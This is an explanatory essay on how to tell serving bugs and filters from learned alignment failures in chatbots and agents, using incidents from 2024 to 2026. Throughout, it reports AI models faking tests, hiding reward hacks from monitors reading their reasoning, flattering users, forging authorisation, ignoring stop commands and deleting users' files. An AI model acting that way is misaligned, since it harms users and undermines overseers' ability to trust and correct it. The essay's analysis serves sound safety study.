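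The sentences themselves are further evidence. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) collects eight examples from ChatGPT's help with a presentation in early May. One described the conversion of PowerPoint slides for Apple's Keynote as "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The metaphor is strained, but the grammar is sound and the goblin stands for a real nuisance in the task. The serving bug that gave ChatGPT's users "a mouse of science" produced phrases with no such meaning. A fault in choosing tokens would also be unlikely to favour goblins, gremlins, trolls and ogres together, since these words are related only in meaning.

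Some of the other evidence is weaker. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in ASCII art, the result looked more like a goblin. However, language models often draw ASCII art badly.

### A prompt as a patch

After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. When employees tested that model in Codex, they noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI added the rule to the system prompt.

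The rule was a fixed line in the prompt, meant to suppress a learned habit. Such a line only makes some words less likely, whereas the filter that stopped ChatGPT from writing "David Mayer" blocked the name whatever the model wrote. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the rule, for people who wanted the creature references back. The published rule applied only to Codex. The TidBITS writer still saw goblins in ChatGPT and added "And don't mention goblins!" to his own instructions.

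*Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test of the Codex prompt. The tester asked five models, ten times each, for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". Without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times. With the Codex prompt, no model answered "goblin". Some other part of that long prompt could have contributed, since it also changed several other answers. GPT-5.5 never chose "goblin" even without the prompt, and answered "garden" nine times out of ten. OpenAI's count of real conversations shows that GPT-5.5 had the habit, so asking for a favourite word is evidently a poor way to detect it.

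Filtering the training data should change the model more deeply than a prompt does, but it may not fully remove the habit either. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that a model can pick up another model's quirks from examples that barely show them. One quirk, a tone that became far more peppy as a conversation went on, passed to the new model through examples with only one question and one answer, where no such change could appear. If a goblin-prone model wrote OpenAI's fine-tuning examples, deleting those with creature words might leave some of the tendency behind, though nobody has shown that this happened.

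### A verbal tic or a warning

Many people enjoyed the story. Sam Altman joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* preferred that OpenAI leave its new auditing tools unused: "Keep AI weird, I say." There is a reasonable case for this view, since OpenAI had asked for playful language and got it, though with one joke badly overused. The habit did no obvious harm, and the company found a likely cause.

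Riedl was more worried, saying that companies spend months training a model and may discover only afterwards that it has learned something unwanted. "We're lucky if it's goblins," he said, rather than white supremacy or information on chemical weapons. The dates support his point about delay, since OpenAI measured the rise in November but connected it with the Nerdy personality only after releasing GPT-5.4 in March, by which time its next model was already in training.

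*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and compares the goblins to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. It argues that a modest part of that story happened in a real product when a model found a shortcut to a narrow reward, then kept using it where the reward had never applied. It concedes that Bostrom's catastrophe also requires an AI that has its own goals and seeks resources, and nothing about the goblins suggests either. The goblins are a clear case of a learned quirk, but calling them an alignment failure would stretch the term.

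The essay is more persuasive about how hard such habits are to detect. OpenAI could count the goblins because the habit involved a single noun. A reward might also teach a model to use its tools a little too often, or to sound surer than it should, and a word search would not find either habit. The essay infers that most such habits go unnoticed, which is plausible, though one obvious case cannot show how many others were missed. The essay is less fair when it describes the fix as asking the model nicely. That was true of GPT-5.5 in Codex, but OpenAI had also removed the reward for later models.

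The small model that learned to fake its tests is stronger evidence for the serious reading than the goblins are, because its users plainly did not want it to cheat, and it kept cheating when the prompt forbade it. But Zhao and colleagues found a way to prevent this. They repeated the training with a penalty for changes in how the model answered when it had no system prompt. The rate of fake tests fell to 0.2% or less under all four prompts they tried, and the model kept most of its improvement at programming. They did not have to identify the cheating beforehand, which would help greatly with habits that are harder to spot than the goblins were. The model had only four billion parameters, however, and the method may not work as well on one the size of GPT-5.5.

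## How outsiders can tell a bug or filter from an alignment failure

OpenAI traced the goblins by searching its own reward signals and training data. People outside a company usually have only the chatbot's answers and other users' reports. These can be good evidence about the cause, but each of the usual tests would have pointed to the wrong cause in at least one known case.

### Where the oddity appears

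The easiest test is to repeat the request somewhere else. If an oddity appears in a company's app but not in its API, it probably comes from something the app adds, such as a filter, system prompt or harness. The best evidence about the names ChatGPT would not write was that the API could produce them. If the developer has published the weights, outsiders can also run the model themselves, as they did with DeepSeek's R1.

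An oddity that appears in both a chatbot's app and its API can still be a bug. In August 2025, Claude gave bad answers in both because the faults were on servers that handled app and API requests alike. A developer who compared the two might have wrongly blamed the model's weights.

An oddity that appears in the app but not the API can still be learned behavior, because the two can run different weights under one name. Willison (2025) describes the GPT-4o in ChatGPT as a custom model, to which OpenAI had made five major updates in a year. Any of those updates could have trained in a habit that appeared only in the app.

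### When it starts and stops

Odd behavior that starts suddenly usually means that someone changed the software, especially if several models go wrong on the same day. Learned habits tend to arrive with a new model and stay until the next one. But a company can replace a model without changing its name, so a learned habit can also appear and disappear as quickly as a server fault.

To a user, ChatGPT's sycophancy episode in April 2025 would have looked much like an outage. OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm.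 On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Training caused the behaviour. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The behaviour stopped abruptly only because OpenAI could restore the old weights.

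Flattery was a much clearer alignment failure than the goblins, because OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it. But people use the word "bug" for almost anything unwanted. Willison, for example, called the flattery "an AI personality bug".

The Sunday night repair also shows that a fix can work without revealing the cause, since new instructions reduced a behaviour that came from the weights. Users could not easily have connected the behaviour with a new model, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it prominently. OpenAI's own tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it. Only some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off.

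### Wording, output and users

Rephrasing a request can help to identify a filter. A rule that looks for a listed name should let a nickname or a misspelling through. A learned habit is more likely to respond to the meaning of the request, as R1's censorship usually did. However, a filter that uses a classifier can also respond to meaning, and a glitch token is a learned fault that depends on one exact string.

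The way an answer fails is also evidence of the cause, though not conclusive. A fixed error message, a half-written name or a stray Thai character suggests a fault or filter outside the model, while a fluent answer with strange content suggests that the cause is in the model's weights. There are exceptions to both. The fault that made Claude's servers drop the most likely token could produce a fluent sentence that names the wrong city, and DeepSeek-V3's stock apology comes from the weights even though it reads like an error message.

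If the affected users share only a type of server or a software version, the fault is probably there. A cluster of affected users is weak evidence of an infrastructure bug on its own. Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, for example, came from a small group of users who had chosen the same personality for it.

### Whether the errors serve an aim

Errors caused by an alignment failure should mostly go in one direction. Suppose a coding agent misreports the results of ten tests. If a harness fault were scrambling the results, the agent should sometimes report a passing test as failed. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that all ten were failed tests reported as passed would be 1 in 1,024.

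Such a run would make random scrambling very unlikely, but the agent might still have no aim. Perhaps most test reports in its training data describe passes, so "passed" is its best guess when a result is missing. A better experiment changes what the agent would have to do to achieve the supposed aim. If the user says that a failing test would be welcome news, an agent that is trying to please should start to report false failures, while an agent that is guessing should keep reporting passes.

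A consistent aim can also be the company's rather than the model's. DeepSeek's filter reliably removed criticism of the Chinese government, but the model was not pursuing any aim when this separate software deleted its answer. Errors that serve no aim may still be learned, as the goblins were. This test can therefore count against an alignment failure without showing that the cause was a bug.

People also readily read intent into a model's behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses a study in which models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain as an accident. But the study also defined hacks to include unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it could equally have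 been playing badly.

### Why the chatbot's own explanation is weak evidence

Many users ask the chatbot what happened, but, as with the blocked names, the model normally has no information about the filters and servers around it. If a sampling fault puts a Thai word into an answer, the word becomes part of the conversation, and nothing marks it as a software error. If a user asks why it used the word, the model will probably give a reason that sounds sensible.

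The reasoning that some models write before they answer is not a reliable record of how they reached the answer, although it looks more trustworthy than an explanation made up afterwards. In experiments where researchers slipped a model a hint about the right answer, the model often used the hint without mentioning it in its reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues report the rate inconsistently, writing in one passage that the models mentioned the hint in 20–30% of cases and in another that they failed to mention it in 20–30%.

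Even a company can rely too much on a model's statements about its situation. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic thought several incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September the company considered that reasoning biased.

A chatbot's account is more useful when it concerns text in the model's context. If a user suspects an odd instruction in the system prompt, and the chatbot quotes the same sentence in several new conversations, the sentence is probably there, because invented quotations would be more likely to vary.

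### How many tries a rare fault takes

A person who sees one strange answer will often repeat the question a few times, get normal answers and conclude that nothing is wrong. For a rare fault, a few tries are far too few. If a fault affects a share *r* of requests, the chance that *n* independent tries all miss it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the tester needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

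| Fault | Share affected | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's misrouted requests, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
| The same bug in early August 2025 | 0.8% | 373 |
| Codex's changes of language | Under 0.25% of sessions | At least 1,197 sessions |
| Claude's misrouted requests on Amazon Bedrock | At most 0.18% | At least 1,663 |
| The same bug on Google's Vertex AI | Under 1 in 250,000 | At least 749,000 |

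A short run of good answers proves little. By the same formula, after 20 normal answers a tester can be 95% confident only that the fault affects less than about 14% of requests.

These figures assume that each try has an independent chance of meeting the fault. Claude's sticky routing violated this assumption because a conversation tended to stay on the server where it began. If routing were perfectly sticky, 373 messages in one conversation would count as a single try, with a 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, so the tester would need 373 separate conversations.

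The tester must also recognise the fault when it appears. A Thai word in an English answer is easy to spot, but slightly worse code is not. Misrouting 0.8% of requests might lower Claude's score on a set of tasks only from 80% to 79.68%. A tester would have to run about 250,000 tasks on the faulty service, and as many on a healthy one, to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level.

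Getting two different answers to the same prompt doesn't prove there is a bug, even at temperature zero, because rounding varies with batch size. In Horace He's experiment, eight of the 1,000 answers had "New York City" where the others had "Queens". At that rate of 0.8%, anyone who ran the prompt 373 times on a similar server would probably get at least one odd answer, even if nothing was wrong. Testers therefore need to know how much the answers vary when the service is working properly.

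### Testing whether two services run the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy of a model and to the service under suspicion. Two answers from one model will rarely be identical, so the test counts how many tokens match, position by position. It then asks whether answers from the same source resemble one another more than they resemble answers from the other source:

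$$D = \bar{k}_{AA} + \bar{k}_{BB} - 2\bar{k}_{AB}$$

The first two terms are the average numbers of matches between pairs of answers from the same source, with one term for each source. The last term is the average for pairs with one answer from each source. If both sources run the same model, *D* should be close to zero.

For example, suppose source A completes a sentence with "the old mill", "the old barn" and "the red barn", while source B gives "a stone barn", "a stone mill" and "a big mill". Pairs from the same source have 1.67 matching words on average, and pairs from different sources have 0.44. *D* is therefore 1.67 + 1.67 − 0.89, or about 2.4.

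To find out whether this could be luck, the tester shuffles all the answers, splits them into two new groups and recalculates *D*, many times. If the shuffled groups rarely produce a *D* as high as the original groups did, the sources probably differ. Six answers are too few for this test because they can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the highest possible *D* would come up by chance one time in ten.

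Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, about ten times each. With that much data, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had rounded a model's weights or added a watermark, a hidden pattern that makes its text identifiable. It was much worse at detecting the mildest rounding, from 32 bits to 16. When a model had been given extra training, a single pass through 1,000 programming examples, the test detected the change in its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time.

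They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that none of the providers saw the results before publication.

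A failed test shows that two services differ, but not why they differ or whether one is worse. Services that were further apart tended to differ more in programming accuracy, but the distance explained only about 39% of the variation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, and found that one provider's GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the real one on maths and science questions. The paper warns that a pass does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

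Later methods deal with services that differ from the advertised model on only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that sends some requests to the advertised model and others to a substitute. Claude's routing bug caused a similar mix by accident. A dishonest provider might also recognise a test and treat it specially, so the test's prompts have to look like ordinary traffic.

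An honest service may also differ from the reference copy for harmless reasons, such as a different level of rounding. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a service falls outside the range of honest variation, using a local copy of the model to score the service's answers. The method met the paper's standard for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest services tested. With a few hundred requests, costing cents, it could detect a substitute behind 10% of requests. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would be much harder to find. A test based on simple averages would need about 156 times as many requests, because the number needed grows with the square of how much rarer the fault is.

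These methods work best with published weights, because the tester can compare a service against a trusted copy. For Claude or ChatGPT, an outsider can only compare two hosts, or the same service at two times. Repeated testing of ChatGPT would probably have detected a change on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released the flattering model. But a broken kernel could have produced the same test result, so the tester would still have had to work out the cause.

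### ChatGPT's unprompted messages, September 2024

In September 2024 a Reddit user called SentuBill posted a conversation that ChatGPT seemed to have started. It began, "How was your first week at high school? Did you settle in well?" Beebom's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Did Message Users First, But It Won’t Anymore* quotes ChatGPT's reply when the user asked whether it had messaged first: "Yes, I did!" Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT ‘Coming Alive’ Fears* (2024) quotes another user, whom ChatGPT had apparently asked about health symptoms mentioned the week before.

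When ChatGPT seemed to message people first, some suspected a doctored screenshot or a transcript from its voice mode. Others hoped it was a new feature. TechRadar's *OpenAI says ChatGPT messaging first was a bug, not a new feature* gave the example of how such a feature could remind users to book a restaurant on a planned trip.

A language model does nothing until software sends it a request, so some part of OpenAI's service must have called the model. Nothing in its weights could have started a conversation by itself, which rules out the most alarming theory, that the model had decided to get in touch. It was still unclear whether the call came from a planned feature, an experiment on a few users or a fault.

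The usual tests would have given mixed results. Both reports came from the app, and both messages used facts from earlier conversations, which the app's memory feature can supply to the model. This suggested a problem in the software around the model. But OpenAI had just released a preview of a new model, and the messages were fluent and considerate, with none of the usual signs of a malfunction, which suggested that the model itself was the cause. Nobody could test the effect of different wording, since the users had apparently written nothing, and two people were too few to show who was affected. Questions about school and symptoms might serve the aim of keeping people talking, but a model with only a few stored facts to respond to would also be expected to ask them.

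OpenAI soon explained that the model had tried to respond to a user's message that had not sent properly and appeared blank, and said it had fixed the problem. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024) includes this explanation in an update. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the model behaved normally. A person given an empty message and a note that the user was about to start high school might well have asked the same question.

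ChatGPT's reply "Yes, I did!" is no reason to doubt OpenAI's explanation. If OpenAI is right, ChatGPT was answering a message and had not sent the first one, so the reply was false. But the model could see only an empty message followed by its own question, and agreeing with the user was an easy way to continue.

SentuBill also shared a link to the conversation, so the screenshot was probably not doctored. But the link could not show whether a blank message had come first, because a blank message looks the same as no message. Developers could have partly checked OpenAI's explanation by sending an empty message through the API along with a few invented facts about the user. If the reply had contained a question about one of those facts, that would have shown that the explanation was possible, but not that it was true.

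### Anecdotes as evidence of scheming

Stories like SentuBill's have played a large part in the debate over whether AI systems already scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they did not count how often such combinations would appear by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all his team's sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

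The paper finds similar weaknesses in the evidence about AI. In the famous story of GPT-4 pretending to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots), a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not. The paper also objects to comparing models with perfect behaviour. Random variation in prompts and answers will make any model misbehave occasionally, so a study needs a control condition that shows how often this happens without any hidden goal.

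Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept that anecdotes can illustrate what a model can do. Their request is reasonable, although one well-documented case can prove that a behaviour exists if the documentation rules out a bug, which a screenshot seldom can.

The same institute later helped fund a large collection of screenshots. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) started with nearly 3.4 million posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026. One language model discarded about 95% of them as irrelevant. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

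Several rules were meant to exclude malfunctions. Posts without a transcript or screenshot scored zero, as did hallucinations and garbled output that didn't seem to serve a goal. When it was unclear whether something was scheming or an ordinary error, the scoring model was instructed to assume an error. In a trial on 52 posts, its scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

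These rules would have excluded ChatGPT's gibberish of February 2024. They work less well for faults that leave the text fluent. Under the scoring instructions, garbled output counts as a result of the model's limited abilities, and the list of common false alarms does not include servers, filters or harnesses. In one incident, Claude wrote itself a message authorising it to publish a website, acted on it, and then insisted that the user had sent it. Claude may have been lying, but a harness that labelled the model's own text as the user's could have produced the same transcript. In the most widely posted incident, an agent kept deleting a user's emails after several commands to stop, but the posts do not show when those commands reached the model.

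Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that telling scheming from malfunction may be the most basic difficulty with their data. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the minimum score of 5. In the only one that scored 8, an agent published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. A fault in choosing tokens could hardly have produced such a long and purposeful series of actions.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Wider use of agents and more faults in the software around them could each explain some of the difference. The project continued as the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice June's total. However, the original study had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March.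 If the methods were comparable, the July count had returned to the earlier level. Most of the 2026 reports came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye (2026), so faults in coding tools would be especially likely to affect the count.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller collection but draws on better records. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took 18 from its own tests and most of the rest from reports by Anthropic and OpenAI. It excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Evaluators and companies can examine full transcripts, and a company can also check its servers, which makes it easier to rule out a bug. But METR cannot include incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to disclose.

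*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds back any report until it can retrieve a supporting source, and warns users not to draw conclusions about causes or about how common incidents are. *Deviant Machines* rates each incident separately for confidence that an AI agent performed the actions and for confidence in the explanation of why. For an unmonitored agent that deleted jobs inside Anthropic, the first rating is medium and the second is low.

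## Mixed causes and the reliability of company explanations

In some incidents, a fault or an instruction triggers the behaviour, and the model's training shapes what follows. A company that mentions only the trigger may be giving a true but incomplete explanation. One way to identify the role of training is to ask whether a different model would have done the same in the same situation.

### A training accident in a Gemini model

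A bug during training can change a model's weights. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which the company had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly.

Suppose a model cheats on a programming task twice by copying the expected answer into its code, and its reasoning mentions the copying only the first time. A grader that can read the reasoning is more likely to penalise the first attempt, so training makes cheating without mentioning it more common.

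Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that did not contribute to any product. During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

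If the signs of hacking fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Searching the model's reasoning for telltale words would have shown a great improvement while the problem got worse.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the grader's access caused the change in wording, but not that it caused the 26% rise, since ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to hack.

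The accident therefore produced a learned disposition, and arguably an alignment failure, because Google wanted fewer hacks but got more hidden ones. Unlike with a server bug, fixing the grader would not be enough to undo the damage. Google would also have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy.

Other companies have had the same kind of accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's "chain of thought", or written reasoning, to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

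OpenAI made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI found that its measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant, so the effect in Google's run was not inevitable. The effect may depend on how much of the training the grader affects, and perhaps on the model. Cheng points to a benchmark in which Gemini models were better than OpenAI's at controlling what their reasoning shows.

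However, OpenAI's result doesn't rule out a rare effect. The reviewer considers a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those. That would be 15 in every million attempts, too few to change the general measure, but the training was so large that they might still have taught the model to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer put the chance that the accident suppressed something of this kind at around 3%.

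Redwood Research thinks Anthropic could easily have caught its mistake by reading 100 random samples of what its graders received. If 8% of samples contain the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 contain it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,200. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it.

### Grok's changed instructions

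On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a user who asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about killings of white farmers. When users objected, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again.

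xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, according to its statement in Gizmodo. The change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company restored the old prompt.

xAI was probably right about the prompt. The remarks began suddenly, and independent researchers obtained similar ones by putting an instruction to treat the claims as true before each question, as UMBC, a university in Maryland, reports. An expert consulted by 404 Media suggested that extra training might have gone wrong instead. That was possible, but changing a prompt is much quicker.

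Grok gave the same explanation as xAI. In *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, Nolan and Smith (2025) asked Grok about the remarks, and it attributed them to an instruction from the company. It also gave a sociologist what it said was the text of the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust this.

The model contributed mainly by following the prompt, as many other models probably would have. It may have contributed more on 15 May, when Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder suggests that the new prompt contained a general instruction to be sceptical of mainstream accounts, and that Grok applied it to the Holocaust. Another model with the same prompt might not have taken the instruction that far.

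It is harder to judge whether the change was really unauthorised. xAI did not name the person responsible, and it had given a similar excuse in February. Grok had been naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, until someone changed its prompt to stop it. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and removed the change. But Grok's answers were still milder in April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder took this as a sign that xAI was also influencing Grok in other ways, perhaps through extra training.

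In May xAI promised to publish its system prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also promised to stop employees from changing them without a review. Published prompts help outsiders, but they contain no information about changes to the weights.

Two months later Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes a post in which Grok's account again attributed the behavior to the instructions, particularly one to "follow the tone and context" of the user. The model must have contributed much more this time than in May, because an instruction about tone doesn't mention Nazis, and many chatbots would match a friendly user's tone but refuse to match a hateful one's.

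### GPT-5.6's deleted files

In July 2026, developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their data. According to Slashdot, one lost almost everything on his Mac, and a few days later the software engineer Bruno Lemos lost his live production database.

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the deletions in a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 16 July. They were most common when users gave Codex full access to the computer, with no automatic review of its commands and no sandbox, a barrier that confines a program to certain folders. The model would try to point `$HOME`, the environment variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then made "an honest mistake" and deleted the personal folder instead.

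An agent can easily delete a user's home folder by accident. Suppose it points `$HOME` to a temporary folder, `/tmp/test`, runs a program that writes files there, and later cleans up with `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. If it runs the clean-up in a new terminal session, `$HOME` means the user's real home folder again, and the command deletes that instead.

GPT-5.6 wrote the wrong command, so the mistake came from its weights, and full access made it more damaging. Willison called the incident "a pretty gnarly Codex bug", but nothing in Sottiaux's explanation suggests that OpenAI's servers or the harness malfunctioned. The word "honest" is plausible, because deleting a user's folder served no apparent aim. But the model may have learned to be careless if training didn't reward it enough for checking the location before deleting anything, as a careful programmer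 would.

Sottiaux's explanation also doesn't obviously cover Lemos's loss. A production database usually runs on a separate machine, so deleting someone's personal folder would not affect it. The phrase "most commonly" in Sottiaux's explanation allows for other causes.

Lemos said that no other model had done this to him, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. Other users have reported similar losses. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with a command that listed three project folders and then `~/`, shorthand for the personal folder (quoted in Willison, 2025). Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* attributes a similar loss to a misplaced backslash. In March 2026, a user in Australia reported mass deletions with GPT-5.4 in a post copied as *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026).

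Models differ in how often they do such things. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions 25.0% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Another model could have deleted the same folder, but a more careful one would probably have deleted it much less often.

OpenAI had warned of such risks before GPT-5.6 deleted users' files, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the company afterwards promised extra safeguards and a postmortem. Safeguards in Codex can limit the damage without making the model more careful. A user of the later GPT-6 Sol, lasertiger, says in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*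 that another destructive session cost more than $10,000, but this report is unconfirmed and involves a different error.

### Gemini's self-abusing replies

In summer 2025, users posted replies in which Gemini insulted itself after failing at a programming task. In one, it repeated "I am a disgrace" dozens of times. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Gemini at Google, replied in August that this was an "annoying infinite looping bug" and that the company was working to fix it.

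A loop explains the repetition. If the model gives a phrase a 98% chance of following itself, it will write the phrase 50 times in a row on average. But that chance comes from the model, so even the loop may have been a learned quirk that the serving software failed to stop.

The loop doesn't explain why Gemini insulted itself. In February 2024 ChatGPT got stuck repeating a harmless phrase, "Happy listening". Something must have made Gemini likely to start insulting itself before the repetition began. It may have learned to do this from the comments of frustrated programmers, or from training that rewarded apologies too much. Another model might have looped in the same conversation, but on a different phrase.

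Google could have separated the looping from the self-criticism by making the sampler avoid repeated phrases and giving Gemini the same hopeless task. If Gemini had still called itself a disgrace even once, the looping bug would have been only part of the explanation.

### When "it was a bug" deserves belief

A believable account gives the date of the change that caused the problem, so that users can check it against their own records. For example, the dates Anthropic gave for Claude Code were too late to explain the February decline in Ben Vanik's logs. The account should also identify who was affected, so that everyone else can serve as a comparison group.

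A company's explanation of a fault has to fit the symptoms, including the odd ones, and someone should be able to reproduce the fault by recreating its supposed cause. The symptoms should also end when the company fixes that cause. This last test is weak on its own, since a new system prompt reduced ChatGPT's flattery even though the model had learned it in training.

The table applies these criteria to what each company said about the incident. "Not reported" means there is no public sign that anyone reproduced the fault.

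| Incident | Dated change | Who was affected | Fits the symptoms | Reproduced | Ended with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's gibberish, February 2024 | Yes | No | Mostly | Not reported | Yes |
| ChatGPT's unprompted messages, September 2024 | No | No | Yes | Not reported | Apparently |
| "David Mayer", late 2024 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly, by comparing the app with the API | Yes |
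| DeepSeek's erased answers, January 2025 | Permanent filter | No | Erasures only | Outsiders recorded the filter at work | No fix |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not reported | Yes |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Roughly, by outsiders | Yes |
| Gemini's self-abuse, August 2025 | No | No | Repetition only | Not reported | Unknown |
| Claude's degraded answers, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly, with published code | Apparently |
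| Codex complaints, autumn 2025 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly, by OpenAI | Not entirely |
| Claude Code's decline, spring 2026 | Yes | Partly | Not the February decline | By Anthropic | Unclear |
| Goblins, explained April 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly, in small models | Not in GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, May 2026 | Partly | No | No details | Not reported | Briefly |
| GPT-5.6's deletions, July 2026 | No | Partly | Partly | Not reported | Unclear |
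| Gemini's training accident, described October 2026 | No | Yes, no users | Yes | Not reported | Yes, in a comparison run |

In the table, Anthropic's account of August 2025 rates highest among those that blame a bug, and Kilpatrick's short reply rates lowest. A low rating means that a claim is unproven, not that it is false. OpenAI's October 2025 report on Codex rates poorly partly because the team found many small faults, and a report that blamed one large fault would have rated higher.

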